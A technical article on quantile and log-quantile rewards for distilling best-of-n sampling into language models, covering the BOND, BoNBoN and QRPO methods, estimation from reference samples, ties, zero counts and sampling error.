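# Quantile and rank-based rewards in best-of-n distillation

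## Best-of-n sampling, its distillation, and where the quantile comes from

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without changing the model. The model generates n responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user sees only the response with the highest score. Best-of-n distillation trains the model to give a response of that quality on the first attempt. Several training methods discard the size of the scores and keep only a quantile, which is the share of the original model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the given response. This quantile appears in the formula for the probability that best-of-n sampling returns a particular response.

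A policy is the probability distribution that a language model assigns to the possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy, or base policy, is the model before the training in question, usually after pre-training on a large body of text and some fine-tuning on example answers. The reward model is a separate network that maps a prompt and a response to a single score. Developers typically train it on human comparisons between pairs of responses, so the score tracks human preference, though imperfectly.

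The standard way to use such a score is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy until its responses score higher on average. If this training goes on long enough, the model loses other abilities and starts to produce responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the reference policy. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

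where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $r(y)$ the score of response $y$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the trained policy's own responses, in units called nats. The weight beta sets the price, and a smaller beta lets the policy move further.

Best-of-N sampling needs no training. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2020, in work on summarisation. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, cite several comparisons in which it had a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence. Its drawback is the computation needed at inference. With N = 16, every answer requires sixteen generations and sixteen calls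 to the reward model. A distilled model generates one response per question, which Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, count as an N-fold saving at inference. Distillation moves the extra computation into training, which is done once.

### The distribution that best-of-N produces

To train a model towards best-of-N, we need to know the target distribution. For a fixed prompt, assume that no two responses have the same score. The quantile reward $u(y)$ is the probability that a random reference response scores at or below $y$, and $u^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly below $y$. The two differ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ because $y$ is the only response with its score.

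Best-of-N returns something at or below $y$ only if all N draws land at or below $y$, and since the draws are independent this happens with probability $u(y)^N$. By the same reasoning, it returns something strictly below $y$ with probability $u^-(y)^N$. Subtracting one from the other leaves the probability that it returns $y$:

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = u(y)^N - u^-(y)^N.$$

Beirami and colleagues prove this by arranging all possible responses along the interval from 0 to 1 in increasing order of score, giving each a length equal to its probability under the reference policy. Sampling from the reference policy is then equivalent to picking a point on the interval uniformly at random. Best-of-N picks N points independently and keeps the rightmost, which lies to the left of $t$ with probability $t^N$.

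Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, in rising order of score, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With N = 4, best-of-N sampling lowers the probability of A to 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, raises that of B slightly to 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.347, and almost triples that of C to 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590.

Two of the papers that launched the subject give formulas that look quite different from this one and from each other. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, whose title abbreviates "best-of-N distillation", write

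$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; u(y)^{N-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{u^-(y)}{u(y)}\right]^{i-1}.$$

This is the difference of N-th powers after factorisation. For any two numbers, $a^N - b^N$ equals $(a-b)$ times the sum of $a^{N-i}b^{i-1}$ for $i$ from 1 to N. Put $a = u(y)$ and $b = u^-(y)$, replace $a-b$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, take $a^{N-1}$ out of the sum, and the BOND formula appears. Amini and colleagues have instead

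$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\, u^-(y)^{N-i}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^i .$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $i$ of the N draws are $y$ and the rest score below it. The sum is the binomial expansion of $(u^-(y)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^N$ without its first term, $u^-(y)^N$, so it reduces to the same difference. For response B in the example, both formulas give 0.347. If two responses share a score, both papers break the tie with a fixed ordering, such as alphabetical order, and the derivation still holds with that ordering in place of the score.

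The formula simplifies when every single response is very improbable, which is the normal situation for text of any length. Then $u^-(y)$ is almost equal to $u(y)$, each of the N terms in the BOND sum is almost 1, and the sum is almost N. In the limit of continuous scores,

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot N\,u(y)^{N-1}.$$

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) starts from the fact that best-of-N multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on the response's quantile. The factor is close to zero for poor responses and rises to N for the best. With N = 16, a response of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

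### The log-quantile reward

The KL-regularised objective has a known solution too, and it has the same shape: the reference policy times a factor for each response. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solve this for $r(y)$, substitute the result into the objective, and the objective turns into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

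Now compare the two factors. Best-of-N multiplies by $u(y)^{N-1}$, apart from a constant, and regularised training multiplies by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. They agree if the reward is $\log u(y)$ and beta is $1/(N-1)$, because

$$\exp\big((N-1)\log u(y)\big) = u(y)^{N-1}.$$

Best-of-N is the exact optimum of ordinary KL-regularised training when the reward is the log-quantile instead of the raw score. N sets the strength of the KL penalty, beta. N = 2 corresponds to a beta of 1 and N = 16 to about 0.067. As N approaches 1, beta becomes infinite and the policy does not change. With the raw score as the reward, the optimum is generally a different distribution, as Amini and colleagues note.

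Because of the logarithm, this reward varies more among poor responses than among good ones. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to its reward, while moving it from the median to the top adds only 0.69. Sessa and colleagues conclude that the reward pushes a model to avoid bad responses more than to seek excellent ones. They conjecture that this property and the reward's dependence on rank alone make it harder to exploit.

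The equivalence also gives a practical way to train. Suppose one sets out to make the policy match best-of-N by minimising the KL divergence from one to the other. For continuous scores,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{BoN}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log u(y)] - \log N .$$

Minimising the left side is the same as maximising the average log-quantile with a KL penalty of weight $1/(N-1)$. Any reinforcement learning algorithm that works with a reward model can therefore do this if it receives log-quantiles instead of scores. Training requires the quantile of each response the policy generates, which in practice is estimated by comparing the response with a sample of reference responses.

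Minimising the KL divergence in the other direction, from best-of-N to the policy, requires no quantile. It amounts to generating best-of-N responses and fine-tuning the model to imitate them. This is the older method, and Meta used a version of it for Llama 2 in 2023. It is valid in theory, but Gui and colleagues got only marginal improvements from it, and Amini and colleagues found that it moved the model too far from the reference policy for the reward it gained.

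All of this treats the sum in the BOND formula as a constant, which is not quite right when the N draws can contain the same response twice. The exact reward has a second term,

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{u^-(y)}{u(y)}\right]^{i-1},$$

which lies between 0 and $\log N/(N-1)$. For N = 16 the upper limit is 0.185. Sessa and colleagues leave the term out of their training reward because, in their experience, it "does not play a significant role".

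The algebra supports them for long responses. The sum falls short of N by a fraction of at most $(N-1)/2$ times $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/u(y)$. A response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with an average probability of one half per token has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the shortfall is negligible unless the response is among the very worst for the prompt. Amini and colleagues also have some experimental support. They trained one set of models to write positive film reviews using the full objective and another using a simpler bound that keeps only the log-quantile and the KL penalty, and the two performed almost identically.

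The correction matters more for short answers. In the example with A, B and C, leaving it out gives probabilities of 0.150, 0.369 and 0.481, whereas true best-of-4 gives 0.0625, 0.347 and 0.590. The worst response, A, is then more than twice as likely as it should be. The same problem arises with yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice tests, and any prompt to which the model nearly always gives the same reply.

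The BOND paper omits a logarithm from the reward in one passage, which could mislead anyone implementing it. In the passage that drops the correction, the reward is the estimated quantile itself. The derivation and a later section include the logarithm, and best-of-N is the optimum only if the reward includes it.

### Why reference quantiles are uniform

If scores are continuous, the quantile of a random response from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To see why, let $s$ be the score that a share $t$ of reference responses fall at or below. A random reference response has a quantile of at most $t$ exactly when its score is at most $s$, which has probability $t$ by the definition of $s$. In the picture with the interval, the quantile is the place where the point lands.

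The argument holds for any prompt, reference policy or reward model. Raw scores might cluster tightly on one prompt and have a long tail on another, but the quantiles are uniform on both. They would be uniform even if the reward model gave each response a random score between 0 and 1, so their uniformity is not evidence that the reward model is good.

Uniformity turns averages over all possible responses, which are too numerous to enumerate, into integrals over the interval from 0 to 1. For the log-quantile reward, the constant $Z$ is the integral of $u^{N-1}$, which is $1/N$, and this produces the factor N in the best-of-N formula. With raw scores there is usually no such shortcut. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that if scores followed a standard normal distribution and beta were 0.1, estimating $Z$ by sampling would take about $10^{40}$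 responses, because rare high scores dominate the average. The paper's own method, QRPO, trains on quantiles instead, so the constant can be computed exactly.

A response's quantile is the probability that the reward model scores it above a random reference response. Under best-of-N, the quantile has density $N u^{N-1}$, so the win rate, which is the quantile's mean, is $N/(N+1)$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. For N = 16, the win rate is 94% and the KL divergence is 1.84 nats, for every prompt and every reward model.

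With real text, these figures are upper limits. Much of the literature had treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses. Best-of-N can at most pick the better one every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. They find the formula accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1.

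Uniformity fails in the same circumstances. The three quantiles in the earlier example are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and their average over reference responses is 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a uniform distribution. Even when responses are long, the quantile is not uniform if the reward takes few values. For example, if 30% of reference responses pass a test, every pass has a quantile of 1 and every failure has a quantile of 0.7. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate constant for rewards with only a few possible values, though they treat the share of test cases that a program passes as approximately continuous.

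### Three papers in 2024, and later use

Three papers proposed distilling best-of-N through its exact distribution in June and July 2024. Amini and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, minimised the KL divergence from the policy to best-of-N with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and computed the quantile estimates before training. Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a weighted mixture of both directions of KL divergence, which combines reinforcement learning on the log-quantile with imitation of best-of-N responses.

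The DeepMind group's practical algorithm, J-BOND, also avoids fixing N in advance. It repeatedly distils the best of two responses from a slowly moving copy of the model in training. Taking the best of two from a policy that already behaves like best-of-2 is the same as taking the best of four from the original, since $(u^2)^2 = u^4$, so the effective N keeps growing for as long as training continues.

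Gui and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, managed without estimating any quantile. Their method, BoNBoN, draws n responses per prompt (eight in their experiments) and keeps the best and the worst. One part of the loss has the model imitate the best response. The other part pushes the log-probability ratio between best and worst, measured relative to the reference policy, towards a fixed target of

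$$(n-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\right),$$

or about 18.1 for n = 8. The target follows from uniformity. Under best-of-n the ratio is $(n-1)$ times the difference between the log-quantiles of the two responses, and the average log of the largest and of the smallest of n uniform numbers is a textbook quantity. So the quantile is still in the method, but as an average worked out on paper.

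It is hard to say which of the three works best, because each group's experiments favoured its own method. Gui and colleagues report that BoNBoN had a much better trade-off between win rate and side effects than DPO and IPO, two established methods that learn from pairs of responses. At comparable win rates, DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average response length. In Amini and colleagues' film-review experiment, however, their own method supplied 50% of the models on the frontier between win rate and KL divergence, DPO supplied 42%, and BoNBoN only 4%. Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND only with ordinary reinforcement learning on raw scores, and J-BOND reached higher rewards at the same KL divergence.

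Google immediately used J-BOND to fine-tune the open-weight models Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the reinforcement learning phase used "improved versions of BOND" and two techniques for averaging the weights of several models, but it does not describe the improvements. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Its account of instruction tuning does not mention BOND by name, so BOND's continued use is likely but unconfirmed.

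Quantile rewards are also used outside best-of-N distillation. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model aligned with QRPO, using quantiles estimated from ten reference responses per prompt. QRPO appealed to the developers partly because it needs only a ranking. They could use a reward model for general preferences and a language model as judge for adherence to a written set of values, without putting their scores on a common scale.

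## Estimating a response's quantile from reference samples

A response's quantile depends on every response the reference policy could have given to the same prompt, and for real text nobody can list those. Sampling gets around this, because one can estimate a probability by counting how often an event happens. For each prompt, the steps are:

1. Draw k responses from the reference policy. These are the reference samples.
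2. Score them with the reward model and sort the scores.
3. When the policy in training produces a response to the prompt, score that too.
4. Count the reference samples that this response matches or beats, and divide by k.

As a formula, with $y_1,\dots,y_k$ for the reference samples and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal to 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise,

$$\hat u(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\{r(y_i)\le r(y)\}.$$

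The first two steps must be done for every prompt, but only once per prompt if the reference policy stays fixed during training, because the sorted list can be reused. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts from a dataset of helpfulness dialogues and found that the relation between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt. One prompt's scores are therefore a poor guide to quantiles for another. The papers use between 1 and 200 reference samples.

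Suppose k is 16 and the reference samples for some prompt have these scores after sorting:

−1.8, −1.1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.6

The policy now writes three responses to the prompt.

- A response that scores 0.9 beats eight of the sixteen. Its estimated quantile is 8/16 = 0.5, and its log-quantile reward is log 0.5, or −0.69.
- A response that scores 4.1 beats all sixteen. Its estimated quantile is 1 and its log-quantile reward is 0.
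- A response that scores −2.5 beats none. Its estimated quantile is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

The estimate for the response scoring 4.1 is saturated at 1. A response scoring 40 would get the same estimate, so training would not favour either. With a log-quantile reward, the immediate error is small because the logarithm changes little near 1. If the true quantile were 0.95, the correct reward would be −0.05 instead of 0. The response scoring −2.5 is a much more urgent problem because its estimated quantile is 0, which gives a reward of negative infinity that no optimiser can use.

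### Ties and pass/fail rewards

Different responses almost never tie when scores are continuous, but they often do when the reward takes only a few values. The papers handle ties in three ways. Sessa et al. and Matrenok et al. count the reference samples that score at or below the response, while Amini et al. count only those strictly below. Balashankar et al. give full credit for a win and half credit for a tie.

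Suppose again that 30% of reference responses to a prompt pass a test, such as one that checks a program, and that k is large enough for the counts to be accurate. The last column of the table gives the optimal policy's pass rate when training uses the log-quantile with beta = 1/3, the value that corresponds to best-of-4.

| Rule for ties | Quantile of a pass | Quantile of a failure | Gap | Pass rate after training |
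|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Strictly below | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 100% |
| Half credit | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 86% |

Actual best-of-4 sampling fails only if all four draws fail, so its pass rate is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, which none of the three rules gives.

The gap between the quantiles of a pass and a failure matters more than their absolute values, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Under "at or below", this gap equals the share of reference responses that pass. A correct program therefore earns only 0.05 more than a wrong one on a hard problem with a 5% pass rate, but 0.95 more on an easy problem with a 95% pass rate. "Strictly below" makes the gap largest on hard problems, but it also gives every failure a quantile of 0, which becomes an infinite penalty if the reward uses the quantile's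 logarithm. Half credit makes the gap one half at any pass rate and keeps the average quantile of reference responses at 0.5, as it would be for continuous scores. For a plain quantile reward on pass/fail tasks, half credit looks like the most sensible of the three.

For a log-quantile reward, including the correction term that Sessa and colleagues drop gives an exact answer. If all passing responses are treated as a single response with probability 0.3, its quantile is 1 and the probability of scoring strictly below it is 0.7, so the correction term is 0.31 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Adding this term gives the correct optimal pass rate of 76%. The term is negligible for long responses with continuous scores, but not when scores are tied, however long the responses are.

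Sessa et al. and Amini et al. break ties in their proofs with a fixed ordering, which would make an odd training signal. If the ordering were alphabetical, a correct program would earn a higher reward than another correct program that comes earlier alphabetically.

Matrenok and colleagues have a further reason to care about ties. QRPO trains the policy to match a target probability for each response, so it needs the right value of the constant $Z$, and the formula for $Z$ assumes uniform quantiles. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, they recommend estimating the probability of each value directly, by counting how often it occurs among the reference samples. If $\hat p_j$ is the estimated probability of the $j$-th lowest value, then for the plain quantile reward

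$$Z \approx \sum_{j}\hat p_j\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat p_1+\dots+\hat p_j}{\beta}\right).$$

In the pass/fail example with a beta of 0.1, this gives $0.7e^{7}+0.3e^{10}$, or about 7,376. The optimal policy should then make each passing response about 3 times as likely as before and each failing response 0.15 times as likely, raising the pass rate to 90%. The formula for continuous scores would instead give 2,203, making the target factors 10 and 0.5. The probabilities would then have to add up to 3.35, which no policy can achieve.

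The threshold of ten values is a rule of thumb. A program scored on 100 tests can have 101 different scores, but if most attempts pass all the tests or none, the reward behaves much like pass/fail. Checking how often reference samples tie would be safer than counting possible scores. Matrenok and colleagues did not test rewards with only a few values and leave open how noisy the estimates are in that case.

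Reusing the reference samples as training data, a saving that Matrenok and colleagues point out, creates ties even with continuous scores, because each response ties with itself. Counting samples "at or below" a response's score then gives estimates from 1/k to 1, counting those "strictly below" gives estimates from 0 to (k−1)/k, and giving ties half credit gives estimates midway between the two.

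### When the count is zero

At the start of training, the policy is the same as the reference policy. A training response and its k reference samples are then k+1 independent draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the lowest. So on average one response in k+1 has a count of zero, or one in 17 when k is 16. In a batch with one response to each of 128 prompts, seven or eight responses on average will have an infinite penalty at the first step, and a single one makes the batch average infinite.

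The problem becomes rarer as the policy improves. For a policy that has reached best-of-N, a zero count is as likely as N independent draws all landing below all k reference samples, which has probability

$$1\Big/\binom{N+k}{k}.$$

With N = 4 and k = 16, that probability is 1 in 4,845. Training still has to get through the early steps, and even this rate is too high for an infinite reward.

Amini and colleagues describe the logarithm of the counted quantile as a biased but consistent estimator, meaning that it is wrong on average for any fixed k but converges to the true value as k grows. As defined, the estimator has infinite bias. A response with true quantile p has probability $(1-p)^k$ of a zero count, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and any chance of that outcome makes the average minus infinity. Any finite reward computed from the k comparisons is also biased, because its average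 is a polynomial in p of degree at most k, which is finite at p = 0, where log p is not. Every practical estimate of the log-quantile therefore has to distort it somewhere, and it is sensible to do so at the lowest quantiles.

The full objective that Amini and colleagues derive stays finite even when the estimated probability of scoring strictly below a response is zero, because their binomial formula still includes the probability that all N draws are that very response. This helps very little in practice. For the earlier 100-token response, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, the log-probability under best-of-4 is about −76 if one of 16 reference samples scores below it and about −277 if none does. Their simpler bound lacks the term for all N draws being the same response, so it goes to minus infinity when no sample scores below.

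Permutation tests have the same problem. A researcher computes a statistic, randomly shuffles the data's labels many times, and counts how many shuffles give a statistic at least as extreme. The share of such shuffles is supposed to be the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance alone. If no shuffle is as extreme, the p-value comes out as zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate that with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

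Their remedy is to add one to both the count and the number of samples. For quantiles this gives

$$\hat u_{+1}(y)=\frac{\text{count}+1}{k+1},$$

which amounts to including the response among its own reference samples. Phipson and Smyth justify the formula by showing that, when the observed result comes from the same distribution as the comparison samples, every count from 0 to k is equally likely. The probability of a count of at most c is then exactly (c+1)/(k+1). The add-one estimate thus has a precise meaning of its own, as the share of reference responses that would do no better in the same comparison. It is slightly too high as an estimate of the quantile, by (1−p)/(k+1) on average, or 0.03 for a median response when k is 16.

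Programmers usually fix this by setting a floor and replacing any estimate below it with the floor itself. With a floor of 10⁻⁸, the lowest possible reward is −18.4, whereas a response that beats one of 16 samples gets −2.8, so a single reference sample can change the reward by almost 16. Even a response at the true 10th percentile has a 19% chance of beating none of the 16 and getting the lowest reward. A floor around 1/k avoids such jumps but treats counts of 0 and 1 alike.

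Amini and colleagues took a different route in their summarisation experiments. They estimated the log-quantile from 200 samples and then fitted a smooth curve of the form

$$\log \hat u = -a\,e^{-b\,r},$$

where r is the score and least squares determines a and b. For positive a and b the curve lies below zero everywhere and climbs towards it as the score rises, so it removes both the infinite penalty and saturation. Taking the exponential of both sides gives the cumulative distribution of a Gumbel variable, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities. The fit is thus equivalent to assuming that the scores of reference responses follow a Gumbel distribution. It also brings the size of scores back into a reward that was supposed to ignore it, which weakens the reward's invariance to rescaling.

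The table compares the remedies on the three responses from the example. The fitted curve uses 15 of the 16 reference scores because the lowest has no score strictly below it. Least squares gives a = 1.36 and b = 0.68.

| Score of response | Plain count | Add-one | Floor of 10⁻⁸ | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.69 | −0.64 | −0.69 | −0.74 |
| 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| −2.5 | −∞ | −2.83 | −18.4 | −7.4 |

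The curve's value of −7.4 corresponds to a quantile of about 0.0006. Sixteen samples are too few to support such a precise figure, which comes almost entirely from the curve's assumed shape.

Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026) point out in *permApprox* that add-one counts can never give a value below 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of samples. This is too coarse for a researcher who tests thousands of hypotheses at once. Their method fits a curve to the extreme tail of the shuffled statistics and keeps ordinary counts elsewhere. Earlier methods of this kind sometimes fitted a curve with a definite end point and so still produced zeros, which Peschel and colleagues prevent by forcing the end point to lie beyond the observed value. One could estimate quantile rewards in the same way, with a curve below the lowest reference sample and counts everywhere else. The reward would then depend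 on rank alone for all but the worst responses.

Best-of-N distillation probably does not need this refinement. The difference between a p-value of 0.001 and one of 0.00001 matters in genetics, but a policy trained towards best-of-N should hardly ever produce responses at either quantile. Suppose we know every quantile exactly but replace those below 1/17 with 1/17. For N = 4, the optimal policy then produces responses from that bottom seventeenth about once in 21,000 attempts instead of once in 83,521, and both rates are negligible. Add-one counts are a reasonable default because they are simple, keep the penalty moderate and require no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

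Sessa and colleagues may have run into infinite rewards, depending on which reward they used with their 16 samples. One passage in their July 2024 preprint omits the logarithm, as does the version published at ICLR in 2025. A plain quantile reward, without the logarithm, would have caused no infinities, but with N = 8 and the same beta, the win rate would be 86% instead of 89%. The omission is most likely a slip. In any case, the paper plots average log-quantiles estimated from 32 samples. A single zero count would have made such an average infinite, so the code must have handled zeros somehow.

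### Making do with two samples

J-BOND compares each response with samples from the anchor, a copy of the policy that changes during training. Reference scores prepared in advance would soon be out of date, so Sessa and colleagues draw fresh samples from the anchor. They draw only two per prompt because generating text is the slowest part of this kind of training.

With two reference samples (k = 2), estimating the quantile by counting can only give a log-quantile of minus infinity, −0.69 or 0. J-BOND replaces this with a simpler reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if the response scores below both samples, and 0 otherwise. A response that beats only one sample therefore gets the same reward as one that beats both. Giving that middle case its own reward showed no benefit in the BOND paper's experiments.

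The constant comes from a condition on the median response. A response with true quantile p loses to one random sample with probability 1 − p, and to two independent samples with probability (1 − p)². If the penalty for losing to both is α, the average reward is α(1 − p)². Sessa and colleagues require this to equal log p when p is one half:

$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12\right)^2=\log\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=4\log\tfrac12=-\log 16.$$

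The average reward is then −log 16 · (1 − p)², which one can compare with the true log-quantile at other values of p.

| True quantile p | Average two-sample reward | log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.72 | −4.61 |
| 0.1 | −2.25 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

The match at 0.1 is good, but the derivation doesn't require it; the two curves just happen to cross again near 0.11. At the 1st percentile the penalty is much too small, since it can never exceed 2.77. The reward is also too flat near the top. At p = 0.9 it rises half as fast as the logarithm, and at p = 1 it stops rising.

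The optimal policy depends only on each response's average reward, because the regularised objective is linear in the reward and the noise from individual comparisons cancels out. For N = 2, the value J-BOND uses, a two-valued reward computed from two samples leads to nearly the same policy as the exact log-quantile. The policy that maximises the average two-sample reward with a beta of 1 has a win rate of 67.6% against the anchor at a KL divergence of 0.21 nats, compared with 66.7% at 0.19 nats for true best-of-2. The two-sample reward is noisy, however. A median response receives −2.77 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and training has to average this out over many prompts.

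For large N, the flatness near the top is a handicap, because the policy should concentrate where the reward hardly varies. In the BOND paper, Sessa and colleagues reimplemented the method of Amini and colleagues with fixed values of N from 4 to 512, and J-BOND had the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Their reimplementation also used the two-sample reward, because they judged that proper estimates would take too much compute with millions of prompts. If the two samples come from a fixed reference policy, the best attainable win rate at N = 512 is about 98.5%, compared with 99.8% for true best-of-512. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that J-BOND makes better use of two samples, but weak evidence against Amini and colleagues' method, which was designed to use hundreds.

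The treatment of ties also matters here. The paper's main text penalises a response that scores strictly below both samples, while one formula in the appendix has "at or below". Suppose again that 30% of samples pass a test. Under the strict rule, a failing response is penalised only when both samples pass, which happens 9% of the time, so its average reward is −0.25, compared with 0 for a passing response. Under "at or below", a failing response always receives the full −2.77, and a passing response averages −0.25 because it ties with two passing samples 9% of the time. The gap between passing and failing is ten times as large under the second rule.

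### Learning the quantile

Counting estimates a response's quantile using only samples for the same prompt. Two requests to summarise similar news articles probably have similar score distributions, but the samples for one are not used in the estimate for the other. Sessa and colleagues tried to exploit such similarities by training a second language model to predict quantiles.

The model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a probability. To train it, they draw one reference sample for the prompt and check whether it scores at or below the response. The label is 1 if it does and 0 if not, and the loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. One sample per prompt is enough because the label is correct on average. If a response has a true quantile of 0.7, its label is 1 with probability 0.7, and the expected loss

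$$-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$$

is lowest when the prediction q is exactly 0.7. The classifier never sees a true quantile, only single comparisons, and it has to pool them across similar prompts and responses to do well.

Sessa and colleagues tested this on XSum, a task in which a model writes one-sentence summaries of news articles. They initialised the classifier from the reference policy and trained it alongside the policy itself, with N = 8. They report that the KL divergences from best-of-8 and the average log-quantiles were "very comparable" to those from counting, which used 16 samples per prompt. The classifier used a sixteenth as many reference samples, though the compute needed to train and run a second model partly offsets the saving.

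The classifier also avoids zero counts, since its output lies strictly between 0 and 1, though it can still come very close to 0. Unlike counting, however, a network that takes the response's text as input might give a higher quantile to the response with the lower score, and the policy would then train on an ordering that differs from the reward model's. Sessa and colleagues call their approach naive and suggest constraining the predictions to follow the order of the scores, or assuming that scores have a fixed shape such as a normal distribution. Amini and colleagues had a similar idea and left it to future work. So far, a learned quantile has been shown to work on one task with one value of N, and it is unclear how well it would work on the varied prompts of a general-purpose assistant.

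## How many reference samples are needed, and what they cost

A quantile estimated from k reference samples is a proportion, so its error behaves like the error of an opinion poll. Each reference sample scores at or below a response of true quantile p with probability p, independently of the others. The estimate is therefore right on average and has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat u)=\frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

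With k = 16 reference samples, the standard deviation of the estimated quantile is 0.125 for a median response and 0.054 for one at the 95th percentile. Halving either figure takes four times as many samples.

Whether errors of this size matter depends on how much the true quantiles differ. For reference responses they are uniform between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. The average error variance over the same responses is

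$$\int_0^1\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,dp=\frac{1}{6k},$$

so the ratio of noise to signal is 2/k. With a single reference sample, the noise has twice the variance of the signal. With two samples they are equal, with 16 the noise is an eighth of the signal, and with 200 it is a hundredth.

These errors distort the distance between two responses but cannot reverse their order, provided that both are compared with the same reference samples. The response with the higher score matches or beats every sample that the other one does, so its count is at least as large. Two random reference responses get the same count with probability 2/(k+2), which is two thirds for k = 1, a ninth for k = 16 and 1% for k = 200.

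Regularised training uses the difference between responses' rewards, since adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. If two responses are d apart in true quantile, the estimated gap is the share of the k reference samples that land between them, with variance d(1−d)/k. For a true gap of 0.1 and k = 16, the estimate has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.075, and 19% of the time no sample lands in the gap.

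A stricter requirement is that the estimate be accurate for every possible response to a prompt at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result from 1956, covers this case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\max_y\,|\hat u(y)-u(y)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

For k = 100 and δ = 0.05, the largest error is at most 0.136. For k = 16 the bound is 0.34, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 738 samples. The guarantee holds for one prompt at a time, so in a large training set the error may exceed the bound on up to 5% of prompts.

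### Error in the log-quantile

Best-of-N distillation trains on the logarithm of the quantile, and taking the logarithm biases the estimate. If the true quantile is 0.5, an estimate of 0.6 raises the log-quantile by 0.18 while an estimate of 0.4 lowers it by 0.22, so the two errors no longer cancel. Amini and colleagues prove that the bias is always downward, using Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average). Leaving aside counts of zero, which make the average infinite, the bias is roughly −(1−p)/(2kp), where p is the true quantile and k is the number of reference samples. For a median response and k = 16, this is a small bias of −0.03.

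The second change is to the spread. Near p, the logarithm has slope 1/p, so the standard deviation becomes roughly

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{kp}}.$$

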